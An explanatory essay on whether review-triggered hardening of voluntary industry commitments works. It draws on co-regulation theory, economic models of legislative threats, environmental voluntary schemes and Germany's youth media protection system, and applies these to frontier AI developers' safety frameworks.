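# Does review-triggered hardening of voluntary commitments work for frontier AI developers?

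## What review-triggered hardening is

Review-triggered hardening is a bargain between a government and an industry. The industry promises to reach a public goal, and the government holds off on legislating. Someone measures the results for a review at a time both sides agreed in advance, and a binding law follows if the industry has fallen short. European authorities have tried versions of this bargain for television programmes, online hate speech, car emissions and phone chargers. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have also made voluntary safety promises. Whether those promises can become binding in the same way depends on which parts of the bargain are in place.

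Hardening turns a voluntary commitment into an obligation that a public authority can enforce. In theory, review-triggered hardening makes this stricter stage part of the agreement from the start, and the companies know what will trigger it. Many real arrangements leave one or more of these parts vague. Many commitments also harden without any review, when a scandal or a change of government leads to a law that nobody had planned.

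### The five working parts

Household paint gives off solvent vapour, which pollutes the air. In an invented example, a country's paint makers sign an industry covenant, a negotiated promise to a government to reach a stated target, usually in place of a law. They agree to cut the average solvent content of the paint they sell from 100 grams per litre to 60 by 31 December 2029.

The promise has a starting point, a target, a date and a list of signatories. Without the number, the makers would have promised only to "reduce solvents significantly", which they could hardly fail to do. An average also allows for a free rider, a company that benefits from an industry promise without bearing its share of the cost. If a maker with a fifth of the market stays at 100 grams, the others must get down to 50 for the average to reach 60.

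For the **measurement**, an independent laboratory buys 300 tins from shops early in 2030, tests them and weights the results by sales. If the makers reported their own figures, the ministry would know only what they chose to tell it. A high compliance rate alone also proves little, because an industry can perfectly obey a weak code. In *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens* (2002), a study for the German federal government, the German media lawyers Wolfgang Schulz and Thorsten Held distinguish an "adequacy check", which looks at the level of protection the written rules offer, from a "compliance check", which looks at whether companies follow them.

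The ministry must carry out the **review** and publish a finding by 30 June 2030. A built-in review is an evaluation of results whose date or occasion the parties fix when they set up the arrangement. Without a fixed date, the ministry could always wait for better data. The choice of reviewer also matters, because officials who negotiated the covenant have some reason to find that it went well.

The **trigger** is the finding or event that moves the arrangement to its stricter stage, in this case a measured average above 60 grams. A ministry could instead reserve the right to act on "insufficient progress". It could then excuse a result of 61 grams after a fire at a supplier's factory, but the makers could also lobby it over whether their progress was insufficient.

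The **fallback** is a ban, from 1 January 2031, on selling any paint with more than 60 grams per litre. A statutory fallback can be more or less ready for use. Parliament may have already passed the ban, to take effect only once triggered. It may have given a minister the power to issue the ban by ordinance. Schulz and Held list this option among the tools for cases where self-regulation fails, citing a clause in Germany's former Waste Act. Or the government may have said only that it would introduce a bill, which parliament would still have to pass.

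### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Writers use "self-regulation" for arrangements that have little in common legally. Strictly, it means rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, with no legal role for the state. Three other designs fall between that and ordinary law, and the paint makers could have ended up with any of them.

#### An industry body under an existing statute

In regulated self-regulation, also called co-regulation, a statute sets the framework for the industry's rules and the body that applies them. A public authority recognises and supervises the body and can step in. Schulz and Held's definition, in its English version, is "self-regulation that fits in a framework set by the state".

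Australian broadcasting had a complete system of review-triggered hardening, which Schulz and Held studied through documents and interviews with 18 broadcasting and telecommunications experts in June 2001. Associations of commercial broadcasters wrote codes on matters such as the protection of children, advertising and news. The regulator at the time, the Australian Broadcasting Authority, registered a code if it met the statute's conditions, including that the public had had a chance to comment. If a code failed, or if the industry did not write one, the authority could issue its own binding standard.

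The authority could not directly punish a station for breaking a code. If a station broke it persistently, the authority could make compliance a condition of the station's licence and then penalise the next breach. This let it deal with one bad station while keeping the code in place for everyone else. The telecommunications version also covered free riders. A code bound only the companies that had signed it, but once the regulator had registered it, the regulator could order any company in the sector that broke it to comply. One of the Australian experts said that the state had given away none of its powers.

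The national parliament could also amend the broadcasting codes, but the experts agreed that this had so far been a theoretical possibility with hardly any effect in practice.

#### A promise backed by the threat of a law

Here there is no statute yet, and the paint makers sign because they expect one otherwise. This legislative threat is the chance, as the companies see it, that a binding law will follow if they do not act. Economists have formally modelled how large the threat must be and what kind of promise it produces.

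Researchers disagree about whether this counts as co-regulation. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Study on Co-Regulation Measures in the Media Sector* (2006), prepared for the European Commission, required a legal connection between the industry's rules and the state's. An informal agreement or a favourable mention in a minister's speech did not qualify. The legal scholar Julia Black had called self-regulation under threat "coerced self-regulation". An Oxford group whose work the institute reviewed took a wider view and saw at least "co-regulatory oversight" wherever an industry thinks the state might act if the industry does not.

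The practical difference matters more than the label. The Australian regulator could issue a standard under powers it already held. A government that has only threatened to legislate must draft a bill, win a majority for it and face the same companies' lobbyists again, possibly after an election.

#### A voluntary code for complying with a law in force

Suppose instead that the law already requires paint makers to keep solvent emissions as low as is technically feasible. The industry then writes a code under which 60 grams per litre meets that duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the law. If the code turns out to be weak, the authority can still enforce the statute.

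In this design the obligation exists from the start, so the code's failure does not create a new one. The details may harden, however, for example when the authority stops accepting the code as a sign of compliance or when lawmakers write the 60 grams into the statute.

People who argue from precedent often treat evidence about one of these designs as evidence about another. An industry body's good record under a regulator's supervision is weak evidence that a threat alone will work as well. When companies sign a code under a law already in force, we learn little about what they would have promised without that law.

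### Where the idea comes from

The German term *regulierte Selbstregulierung* (regulated self-regulation) entered legal scholarship in the mid-1990s. Schulz and Held credit Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a media and administrative lawyer who later sat on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, and cite works of 1995 and 1996. By 2001 the subject was established enough to have had a symposium, held in honour of Hoffmann-Riem's 60th birthday and published as *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Steuerungskonzept des Gewährleistungsstaates*. A "Gewährleistungsstaat" is a state that guarantees a public service or goal without providing it itself.

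These scholars started from the weaknesses of direct command. Companies know more about their own field than the state does, and the gap grows as the field changes faster. They resist rules that ignore their interests, or move to a country with easier ones. And the state cannot order anyone to be inventive. Handing companies part of the task was meant to draw on their knowledge and secure their cooperation. The state retained some control through time limits, evaluation, sanctions and an *Auffangnetz*, a safety net of state rules in case the industry failed. These tools already include most of the five working parts.

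In the English-speaking world, Ayres and Braithwaite developed a parallel line of thought in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), drawing on game theory and case studies of regulators at work. Their best-known device is a pyramid with self-regulation at the base and direct commands with punishment at the tip. In a later online summary, also titled *responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes a presumption in favour of softer strategies until they fail. Companies cooperate at the base because they can see that regulators are able to escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite write in the 1992 book that the more sticks regulators hold, "the greater the success regulators will achieve by speaking softly". Review-triggered hardening moves up the same pyramid, but the date for deciding whether to escalate is fixed in advance.

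The Hans-Bredow-Institut study drew attention to a limit of this argument. A regulator may avoid imposing a very severe sanction because of its side effects, such as lost jobs. Companies that expect this will take the threat less seriously, so a moderate sanction that the regulator is willing to use can be more effective than a drastic one.

The European Union made these ideas official policy in December 2003, when the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission (which proposes laws) concluded their *Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making* (2003). They defined co-regulation as a mechanism in which a legislative act entrusts its objectives to recognised parties in the field, such as companies, unions or associations. The affected parties could then settle practical arrangements by voluntary agreement. The legislators were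 to specify in the act what would happen if a party did not comply or the voluntary agreement failed. One suggested measure was a revision clause, under which the Commission would report after a set period and, where necessary, propose an amendment or another law.

The institutions settled for much less on pure self-regulation. If an industry failed to observe its own practices, the Commission would "consider the possibility" of proposing a law. The institutions also ruled out both co-regulation and self-regulation where fundamental rights or important political options were at stake, or where the rules had to be uniform in all member states. That limit would exclude much of what governments now want to settle by voluntary code. According to the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement*, a committee of the Parliament had wanted members to refuse any co-regulation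 law that lacked explicit provisions for verification and for a "call-back mechanism", a way for the legislators to take the matter back.

A new agreement replaced this one in 2016, but the same thinking appears in the preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), on audiovisual media. It describes a legislative backstop as an important success factor in getting companies to comply with a code. Lawmakers also asked for specific targets and for regular, transparent and independent monitoring. The preamble gives no data to support the claim about backstops, so it is evidence only of what lawmakers believed.

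### Three meanings of "works"

A minister who says a voluntary commitment has worked may mean that the companies kept their promise, or that harm fell compared with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the commitment. Someone more interested in the law behind the promise may ask whether failure led promptly to a binding rule. The paint covenant can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

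| Result at the end of 2029 | Promise kept? | Less harm than without it? | Binding rule on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 58 grams, which cheaper water-based paint would have brought about anyway | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Average of 65 grams, against 95 without the covenant; the ministry extends the deadline | No | Yes | No |
| Average of 98 grams, the same as without the covenant; the ban starts on 1 January 2031 | No | No | Yes |

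The covenant in the last row was useless as a promise, but it served its purpose by leading to a law. If the ban had started in 2036 instead, the makers would have gained five extra years of selling solvent-heavy paint, and the public would have been better off with a law at the outset. Delay is the main drawback of the bargain, so the test needs the word "promptly".

The three tests also need different evidence. Checking whether companies kept a promise means comparing results with a target, if there is one. Whether and when a rule followed is on the public record. The effect on harm is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's advisers concluded that no valid and reliable method exists for measuring impact empirically in complex regulatory settings. The institute relied instead on documents and a survey of experts.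 It approached more than 270 people, and 76 had returned usable questionnaires by the end of 2005. Many of them worked inside the systems they were judging. Much of the literature on co-regulation relies on informed opinion of this kind.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their main voluntary commitment is a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer tests for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Many frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. The closest idea in the older theory is what Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced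 self-regulation. Each company, rather than its trade association, writes its own rules and sets up an independent check on them, and a state regulator oversees that check. A safety framework by itself provides only the company's part of this design, and the developer writes both the threshold and the test for whether a model has reached it.

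## How the threat of law affects voluntary promises

A voluntary promise about solvents in paint or safety tests on an AI model costs money to keep, but a company that expects a law may still find the promise cheaper than complying with the law. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled how much a company will promise in that situation, and much of the later economic work on legislative threats starts from their model.

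### The price of avoiding a law

The simplest version has one company and one regulator. The company accepts a voluntary standard if

*V(a)* ≤ *p* × *L*

Here *a* is the cut in pollution that the company promises, and *V(a)* is the cost of that cut when the company chooses its own methods. *L* is the company's cost under the law, and *p* is the probability that the law passes if the company promises nothing, so the right-hand side is the expected cost of refusing.

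Suppose a single company makes all of a country's paint. The threatened law would force it to cut solvents by 40 grams per litre with prescribed equipment, which would cost €20 million. If the company used its own methods, a cut of *a* grams per litre would cost €10,000 times *a* squared, so each extra gram would cost more than the last. Cutting the full 40 grams this way would cost €16 million.

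| Chance of a law (*p*) | Expected cost of refusing | Largest cut the company will promise | Smallest cut the ministry will take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | €16 million | 40 grams | 32 grams |
| 0.4 | €8 million | 28 grams | 16 grams |
| 0.2 | €4 million | 20 grams | 8 grams |

At a probability of 0.8, the company will promise everything the law would have required. If the probability halves to 0.4, the sum the company will spend also halves, to €8 million, which is enough for a cut of 28 grams. The promised cut shrinks by only about 30 per cent because the company gives up the most expensive reductions first.

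The last column assumes a ministry that cares only about grams. If it refuses a deal and tries to pass the law, it can expect a cut of *p* times 40 grams. When *p* is 0.4, any promise between 16 and 28 grams leaves both sides better off than an attempt to legislate. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, show that a mutually beneficial deal always exists when there is only one company. A high enough probability that the law passes makes the best cut for society possible, but doesn't guarantee it.

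A weak threat of law therefore also produces an agreement, but a worse one. A minister can announce a deal with industry even when the chance of a law is 0.2, so the existence of a deal doesn't show how strong the threat was. The agreement also depends on the company's own estimate of *p*. AI developers will judge for themselves how likely a legislature is to act, whatever ministers tell them.

### When the law may come anyway

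In the example, a promise is certain to prevent a law. Governments can't really guarantee that, because an election may bring in a majority that never agreed to the deal, or a company that didn't sign may cause a scandal.

Let *q* be the chance that the law comes even though the company kept its promise. If the money already spent does nothing to reduce the cost of the later law, the condition becomes

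*V(a)* ≤ (*p* − *q*) × *L*

With *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.1, the company will spend €6 million and cut 24 grams instead of 28. If *q* is as high as *p*, a promise doesn't make the law any less likely, so the company has no reason to make one, however likely the law is.

Lawmakers can soften this by giving credit for early action. If the later law counted the earlier spending in full, the company would go to nearly 26 grams. A review with a clear trigger should help more, because it makes a law more likely after failure and less likely after success. The threat rewards keeping the promise only through this difference in likelihood, and the company can't tell how large the difference is if a minister keeps full discretion over both cases.

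### Several companies, one promise

Free riding becomes possible when several companies can avoid the law by meeting a joint target. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100. A firm that cuts its emissions by x units loses $x² in profit. The regulator will impose a tax of $4 per unit, enough to make each firm cut to 8, unless the firms reduce their total emissions from 20 units to 16.

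If both firms take part, they share the 4-unit reduction, but if only one does, it must make the whole cut itself. Each cell below lists firm 1's profit in dollars, then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

Sharing the cuts isn't stable, since either firm can raise its profit from $96 to $100 by dropping out. If one does, the other still earns more by carrying on alone ($84) than by giving up and paying the tax ($64). The industry therefore meets its target with one free rider, but this costs twice as much as sharing. One firm cutting 4 units loses $16 of profit, while two firms cutting 2 units each would lose $8 in total.

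Dawson and Segerson extend the result to many firms and conclude that a voluntary agreement can survive free riding. In their example, however, an ambitious target can also make it stable for no firm to take part. With a target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn 36, the same as under the tax.

They assume that the tax is certain if the industry fails. If it comes only with probability *p*, a firm left to meet the original target alone carries on only if *p* is at least 4/9 (about 44 per cent). Both firms would gain from sharing the work at any probability above 1/9 (about 11 per cent). Between those two figures, they lose that gain because neither can hold the other to a deal, so a threat that would get a decent promise from a single company may get nothing from an industry.

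Trade associations are supposed to prevent free riding, but they don't always manage it. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized companies in agreements made through associations. The agency thought that this might have little effect on pollution but could endanger the agreements. In laboratory experiments reported in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (2010), Suter, Segerson and colleagues found that the severity of the threatened tax and participants' ability to communicate were critical to the outcome. Companies can communicate too, but competition law often limits how far they may go in punishing one another for breaking an agreement.

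### Lobbying against the threat

The paint company could also try to lower the probability of a law, *p*, which we have so far taken as given. If €1 million of lobbying lowers *p* from 0.4 to 0.2, refusing the deal costs the company €5 million in expectation (€1 million for lobbying plus 0.2 × €20 million) instead of €8 million. The largest cut it will promise then falls from 28 grams to 22.

Lobbying also limits what a government can gain by threatening a harsher law, because a more costly law gives companies more reason to fight it. If the cost to companies rises from €20 million to €40 million and the probability that the law passes falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the expected cost stays at €8 million.

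*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes a subtler way of lowering the probability of a law. Consumers who want a law must first organise, which takes time and money. Companies can clean up just enough that consumers no longer find the effort worthwhile. In this account, the threat of a law leads to real improvement, which then prevents the law. The economists also tested part of the idea on US releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that companies reduced their releases more where membership grew. This is some of the more direct evidence that threats work, although conservationists can also embarrass or sue polluters, which may explain part of the effect.

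Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) find in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* that whether society gains from such pre-emption depends on which policy instruments the regulator has.

### Promises that buy time

Few voluntary agreements are enforceable in court, so a company that breaks one gains time while the regulator goes back to the legislature.

Suppose the paint company has promised the full 40 grams, which would cost it €16 million now. If it does nothing, the law is certain to follow in five years and will cost it €20 million then. If the company discounts future costs at 8 per cent a year, that €20 million is equivalent to €13.6 million today, so it breaks the promise. At 4 per cent, it is equivalent to €16.4 million, so the company keeps the promise.

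A government can shorten the wait between promise and law, though it can do little about a company's discount rate. If the law followed two years after signing, even the company discounting at 8 per cent would face a penalty worth €17.1 million today and would comply. The penalty must also be close to certain. If the law had only an 80 per cent chance of following after two years, the expected penalty would fall to €13.7 million and breaking the promise would be profitable again. By this reasoning, an early review can do a lot to encourage compliance, but only if a law reliably follows a bad result. The wait was much longer under the European car makers' agreement on carbon dioxide, where about a decade passed between promise and law.

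Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, built a model that combines delay with lobbying. In the model, a polluter gains from signing any agreement, however strict, because it can always sign and then fail to comply, so its willingness to sign is not evidence that it intends to comply. The regulator also doesn't know how heavily the polluter discounts the future. It can set a target so modest that even an impatient polluter would meet it, or a stricter one that the polluter may break.

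The same model helps to explain when a promise is still better than a law. Legislators care partly about public welfare and partly about campaign contributions, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to welfare. In the version with simple quadratic costs, the law requires a share λ of the ideal cut. If λ is 0.25, polluters' contributions get them a law that requires only a quarter of the ideal cut. Contributions and compliance together cost them as much as a cut half the ideal size would, so they would accept a promise of up to half the ideal cut to avoid both expenses.

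If the polluter values a future euro at 64 cents, the strictest promise it will keep falls to 40 per cent of the ideal, still well above the 25 per cent that the law would achieve. With a more honest legislature, where λ is 0.81, the law achieves 81 per cent and the polluter will keep a promise of at most 72 per cent, so the legislature should pass the law rather than rely on a promise.

The published version of *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) concludes that unenforceable agreements can beat legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. So the case for voluntary agreements is strongest for governments whose legislatures are weak against lobbying, provided they are dealing with patient companies. This recommendation is narrower than the one industry associations usually make, and it assumes that the regulator can still get the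 weak law passed when the promise fails, which is hard to achieve in practice.

### What happened in actual schemes

Most of the evidence comes from environmental programmes, few of which were backed by a strong threat of law. According to Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, governments mostly used voluntary programmes for pollutants they had not yet regulated and where authority to legislate might be hard to obtain. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) likewise suggests that some public programmes are weak tools that governments use when political opposition has blocked a tax. The model would predict modest promises from such schemes, which is consistent with the modest results reviewers have found.

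Drawing on new case studies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 2003 report *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* judged the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low. One would expect low efficiency if some companies do the work while others stay out, although case studies can't show how much of the waste came from this free riding.

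Morgenstern and Pizer's *Reality Check* (2007) gave a slightly more favourable assessment. Experts examined seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, including a US programme on toxic chemicals, the UK's Climate Change Agreements and a Japanese business federation's action plan. Most had positive effects, but these were small compared with those of existing trends and forces such as higher energy prices. The gains could also run out quickly once companies had made the easy improvements. Morgenstern and Pizer's later summary, *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, concluded that deep cuts in pollution need mandatory programmes. Seven cases are a small sample, and the editors chose them for what they could teach about design, so the results can't be used to estimate a success rate for voluntary schemes in general.

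Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, published between 1999 and 2007. They counted only measurable changes, such as changes in pollution, recycling or time out of compliance with the law. Participants' results were disappointing, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press report. Darnall partly blamed weak goals, and said that some companies took credit for joining without really adhering to the goals. Companies outside the programmes may have set themselves stricter goals.

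#### Responsible Care

The best-known test of a scheme without sanctions comes from the US chemical industry. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14. In October 1989 the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to accept.

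The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how far emissions should fall. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that US law requires. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic, for example, counted thousands of times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care, but these were large and owned about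 a third of the facilities.

The companies that joined the scheme tended to be bigger, better known and more polluting than others in their sector. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. This is strong evidence about toxic emissions, but weaker evidence about the codes' other subjects, such as emergency planning and worker safety.

Responsible Care also lacked most of what review-triggered hardening requires. It had no numerical target, no outside measurement and no agreed consequence for the industry if the program failed. Its record is evidence against unsupervised promises, but it is little evidence of how much a fixed review and a law ready to follow it would have helped.

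The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to criticism of the scheme by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox said the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

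#### Threats and inspections

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely inspected them and their competitors, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement backed by deterrence.

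The study of explicit threats does not test whether the prospect of a new law makes companies promise more, because the facilities already had a law to obey and were threatened with punishment under it. Its result therefore only appears to contradict Segerson and Miceli. It does fit the theory of strategic delay, since a company under immediate pressure has a reason to sign whether or not it means to act. The UK government's research review, *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, accepts that a threat can motivate companies to regulate themselves, but adds that monitoring may do more to improve outcomes. This is an argument for a government designing a covenant to fund measurement before putting political effort into threats.

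#### A count of 150 schemes

The largest assessment of voluntary schemes is *Using Regulation as a Last Resort* (McCarthy and Morling, 2015), from the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. It covered more than 150 schemes from several sectors and countries, at a time when British policy was to regulate only if nothing else would work. Over 80 per cent performed poorly on at least one measure, and a majority had set relatively unambitious targets, according to RSPB's *Getting the balance right between carrots sticks and belief that people will*. Howe (2015), in *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation*, reported that many schemes missed even those targets and that low participation undermined many of them. According to a summary by TABLE, a forum on food and sustainability, the assessment found that voluntary schemes mainly shifted the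 cost of monitoring from the state to companies, and found no compelling evidence that effective schemes were cheaper.

The headline figure needs careful interpretation because it is fairly easy to fail by performing poorly on at least one of several measures, and many statutes might fail too. The RSPB also campaigns for stronger environmental law, though it had three academics review a draft. The finding about targets is more useful because it matches both the theory and Darnall's explanation. In *Voluntary schemes cannot replace environmental regulation*, McCarthy, the charity's economist, rejected the idea that regulation should be a last resort but did not claim that it had all the answers.

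Much of this evidence is old. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) appears to be the most recent broad academic review. It cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. No comparable review across schemes seems to have appeared since 2020.

### Who joins, and who would have improved anyway

All of these studies face the same difficulty: the companies that choose to join a scheme differ from the rest before it begins.

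Suppose ten paint makers averaging 100 grams of solvent per litre join a scheme, while ten cleaner ones averaging 70 stay out. Five years later, the members average 80 grams and the others 65. Comparing the two groups' cuts or their final levels doesn't show what the scheme did. Members cut 20 grams and non-members 5, so an evaluator might credit the scheme with the difference of 15, but dirty companies usually have more cheap improvements left to make, and these might have switched to water-based paint anyway. Another evaluator, looking only at the final figures, might call the scheme a failure because members are still dirtier than non-members, even though they started out dirtier.

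The bias can run the other way when a programme attracts companies that are already clean. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track recognised facilities with good environmental records, so its members would have been cleaner than ordinary facilities even if the programme had changed nothing. In *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (The Regulatory Review, 2014), Coglianese and Nash, who studied Performance Track at length, urged agencies to acknowledge the severe limits of such programmes.

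King and Lenox dealt with part of the problem by controlling for each company's size, visibility and starting emissions. In one version of the analysis, they also removed every permanent difference between companies. This accounts for a firm that has always been badly run, but not for one that joins in the same year it was already going to replace an old plant.

The effect of a threat to a whole industry is also hard to measure, because the threat influences companies outside the scheme too. If members and non-members both cut 20 grams for fear of a law, comparing them shows no effect, even though the threat has worked. This could explain King and Lenox's finding. Maxwell and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using differences in the strength of the threat, but few industries have differences that researchers can measure.

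Another approach is to estimate what an industry would have done without a commitment and compare that with what it did under one. The economist Christoph Böhringer evaluated a voluntary commitment this way and came to doubt that it worked. He thought monitoring was not enough and that an effective commitment needed more demanding goals, which a government would have to negotiate hard to get.

### Can a weak promise lead to a law?

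Defenders of voluntary schemes can accept most of these findings and still argue that reviewers have compared the schemes with the wrong alternative. Where no majority supports a law, the realistic alternative to a weak scheme is nothing. The scheme may also help prepare for a law by producing data and showing which improvements are feasible.

Keeping a voluntary promise can also change a company's interests. In Dawson and Segerson's example, the firm that makes all the cuts earns 84 while the free rider earns 100. A rule requiring both to cut to 8 units, without a tax, would raise the first firm's profit to 96. A company that has kept a costly promise may therefore come to want a law that binds its competitors. It also has less reason to lobby against such a law, because it has already paid part of the cost.

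Responsible Care is some evidence that voluntary schemes can grow stricter. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's joint research with directly helping the scheme achieve its promise. King later came to believe that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. But in this case outside researchers supplied the measurement and the industry tightened its own code. The example shows that a private scheme can improve under criticism, but it doesn't show that a voluntary scheme can lead to a law.

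Maxwell and colleagues' account, by contrast, suggests that a moderately good scheme may delay a law longer than a useless one, if companies improve just enough to keep consumers from taking political action. The studies that covered many schemes mostly measured pollution, participation and cost, which can't show whether a law would have come sooner without the promise.

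## German youth media protection: industry bodies under a regulator

German youth media protection has had a regulator since 2003, and lawmakers planned an evaluation when they passed the reform. The chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme had neither a regulator nor a fixed outside check on its results. The German case is a useful test of how industry bodies perform under supervision, and of what governments do when a planned review finds faults.

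The rules are set out in the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (2025), or JMStV, a treaty between Germany's 16 federal states. The states signed the first version in September 2002, and it took effect on 1 April 2003. The current version dates from December 2025. The treaty's industry bodies deal with private television and online services, while a federal statute covers cinema films, DVDs and computer games sold on disc. The Hans-Bredow-Institut classed the German systems for television and the internet as co-regulation in its study for the European Commission.

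### How a case runs through the system

The treaty binds every company in its field, whether or not the company joins an industry body. Some content, such as Nazi propaganda or child sexual abuse material, is illegal for everyone. Providers may offer ordinary pornography online only if they make sure that all users are adults. A company may distribute content that could harm the development of younger viewers, such as a violent thriller, but must make sure that children of the relevant ages don't normally watch it. It can do this by showing the film late at night, putting a technical barrier in front of it, or adding an age label that a parent's filter program can read.

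The treaty leaves many decisions to industry bodies, such as whether a particular thriller is unsuitable for 15-year-olds. Commercial television channels have the Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Fernsehen (FSF), and online companies have the Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Multimedia-Diensteanbieter (FSM).

The regulator is the Kommission für Jugendmedienschutz (KJM), a commission that makes youth protection decisions for the states' media authorities. It now has ten expert members. Six come from the media authorities, which also appoint two specialists in technical protection. The states' youth authorities send the other two. Members take no instructions from anyone, and employees of broadcasters and online providers can't join.

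A typical case involves four steps:

1. An industry body applies to the KJM for recognition. The KJM must grant it if the body has independent and competent examiners, adequate funding from a large number of companies, rules that can protect children effectively, and a procedure with sanctions and a complaints office.
2. A company joins the body. Online companies can also accept a body's rules without becoming members.
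3. The body decides. FSF examiners view programmes before broadcast and set the time slot. The FSM handles complaints about its members' online content. If jugendschutz.net, a publicly funded office that checks the internet for violations, suspects a member, it must tell the industry body first. The body then has a week to open proceedings.
4. The KJM can review the outcome, but it may act against the member only if the body's decision, or its failure to decide, exceeded the legal limits of its margin of judgement.

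This margin, called *Beurteilungsspielraum* in German, is roughly the range of answers that a competent examiner could defend. Suppose the FSF's examiners clear the thriller for 10 pm, the slot for content unsuitable for under-16s, but the KJM would have chosen 11 pm, the slot for adult content. If both answers are defensible, the KJM cannot act against the channel. It can act if the examiners cleared the film for 5 pm because they had missed its most brutal scene.

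A channel gets this protection only if it submitted the programme beforehand and followed the FSF's instructions. For programmes that a channel cannot submit in advance, such as live shows, the KJM must first refer the alleged violation to the FSF. None of this applies to content that is illegal for everyone, which the KJM can act against directly.

### What membership is worth

Most violations carry a fine of up to €500,000. The treaty's central standard is vague (content that could "impair" a child's development), so a channel outside the system has to guess how the KJM will judge its thriller, and even a reasonable guess may be wrong. A member that has followed the FSF's ruling doesn't bear that risk. That certainty is valuable to a company that makes such decisions every day.

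In return, members finance the industry body, submit programmes to it and accept its sanctions. Online members also get a gentler procedure, in which the FSM usually points out a violation and lets the member correct it before going further.

When the KJM, a media authority or jugendschutz.net accuses a company of a violation, it must mention that the company could join a recognised industry body and explain the legal consequences. Online companies with fewer than 50 employees or fewer than ten million hits a month have a further incentive to join, because an industry body can serve as their youth protection officer if they need one.

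This arrangement handles free riders better than the voluntary agreements in Dawson and Segerson's model, where a company could gain by staying out. A German company that stays out still has to obey the treaty, but without the protection that members get. The statutory fallback is also already in force, so if the KJM withdrew a body's recognition, the body's members would come under the KJM's direct supervision.

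However, the advantage of joining depends on how quickly and reliably the KJM punishes outsiders. It also depends on companies staying within the KJM's reach, since an online provider that finds German rules too strict can move abroad and offer the same content without any barriers.

### The evaluation of 2007

When the federal and state governments agreed on the 2003 reform, they also decided that outside experts should evaluate it after an introductory phase, partly because regulated self-regulation was new. The institute they chose had also studied co-regulation for the Commission. It published the results on 30 October 2007, four and a half years after the treaty took effect. It had released the part on computer games early, in June, because politicians considered it urgent.

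The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems* (2007) first assessed whether the rules, organisations and procedures suited their purpose, then examined how people applied them. It drew on a workshop with those involved, expert interviews, shop visits, test orders, the authorities' statistics, court decisions and research literature. A second institute studied what parents, young people and teachers thought of youth protection.

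This covers both the "adequacy check" and the "compliance check" that Schulz and Held distinguished in 2002. The institute was independent of the media companies but had some intellectual stake in the idea, because Schulz had helped develop the theory and had led the institute's study for the Commission. The evaluation was nevertheless designed to look for faults, and it found many.

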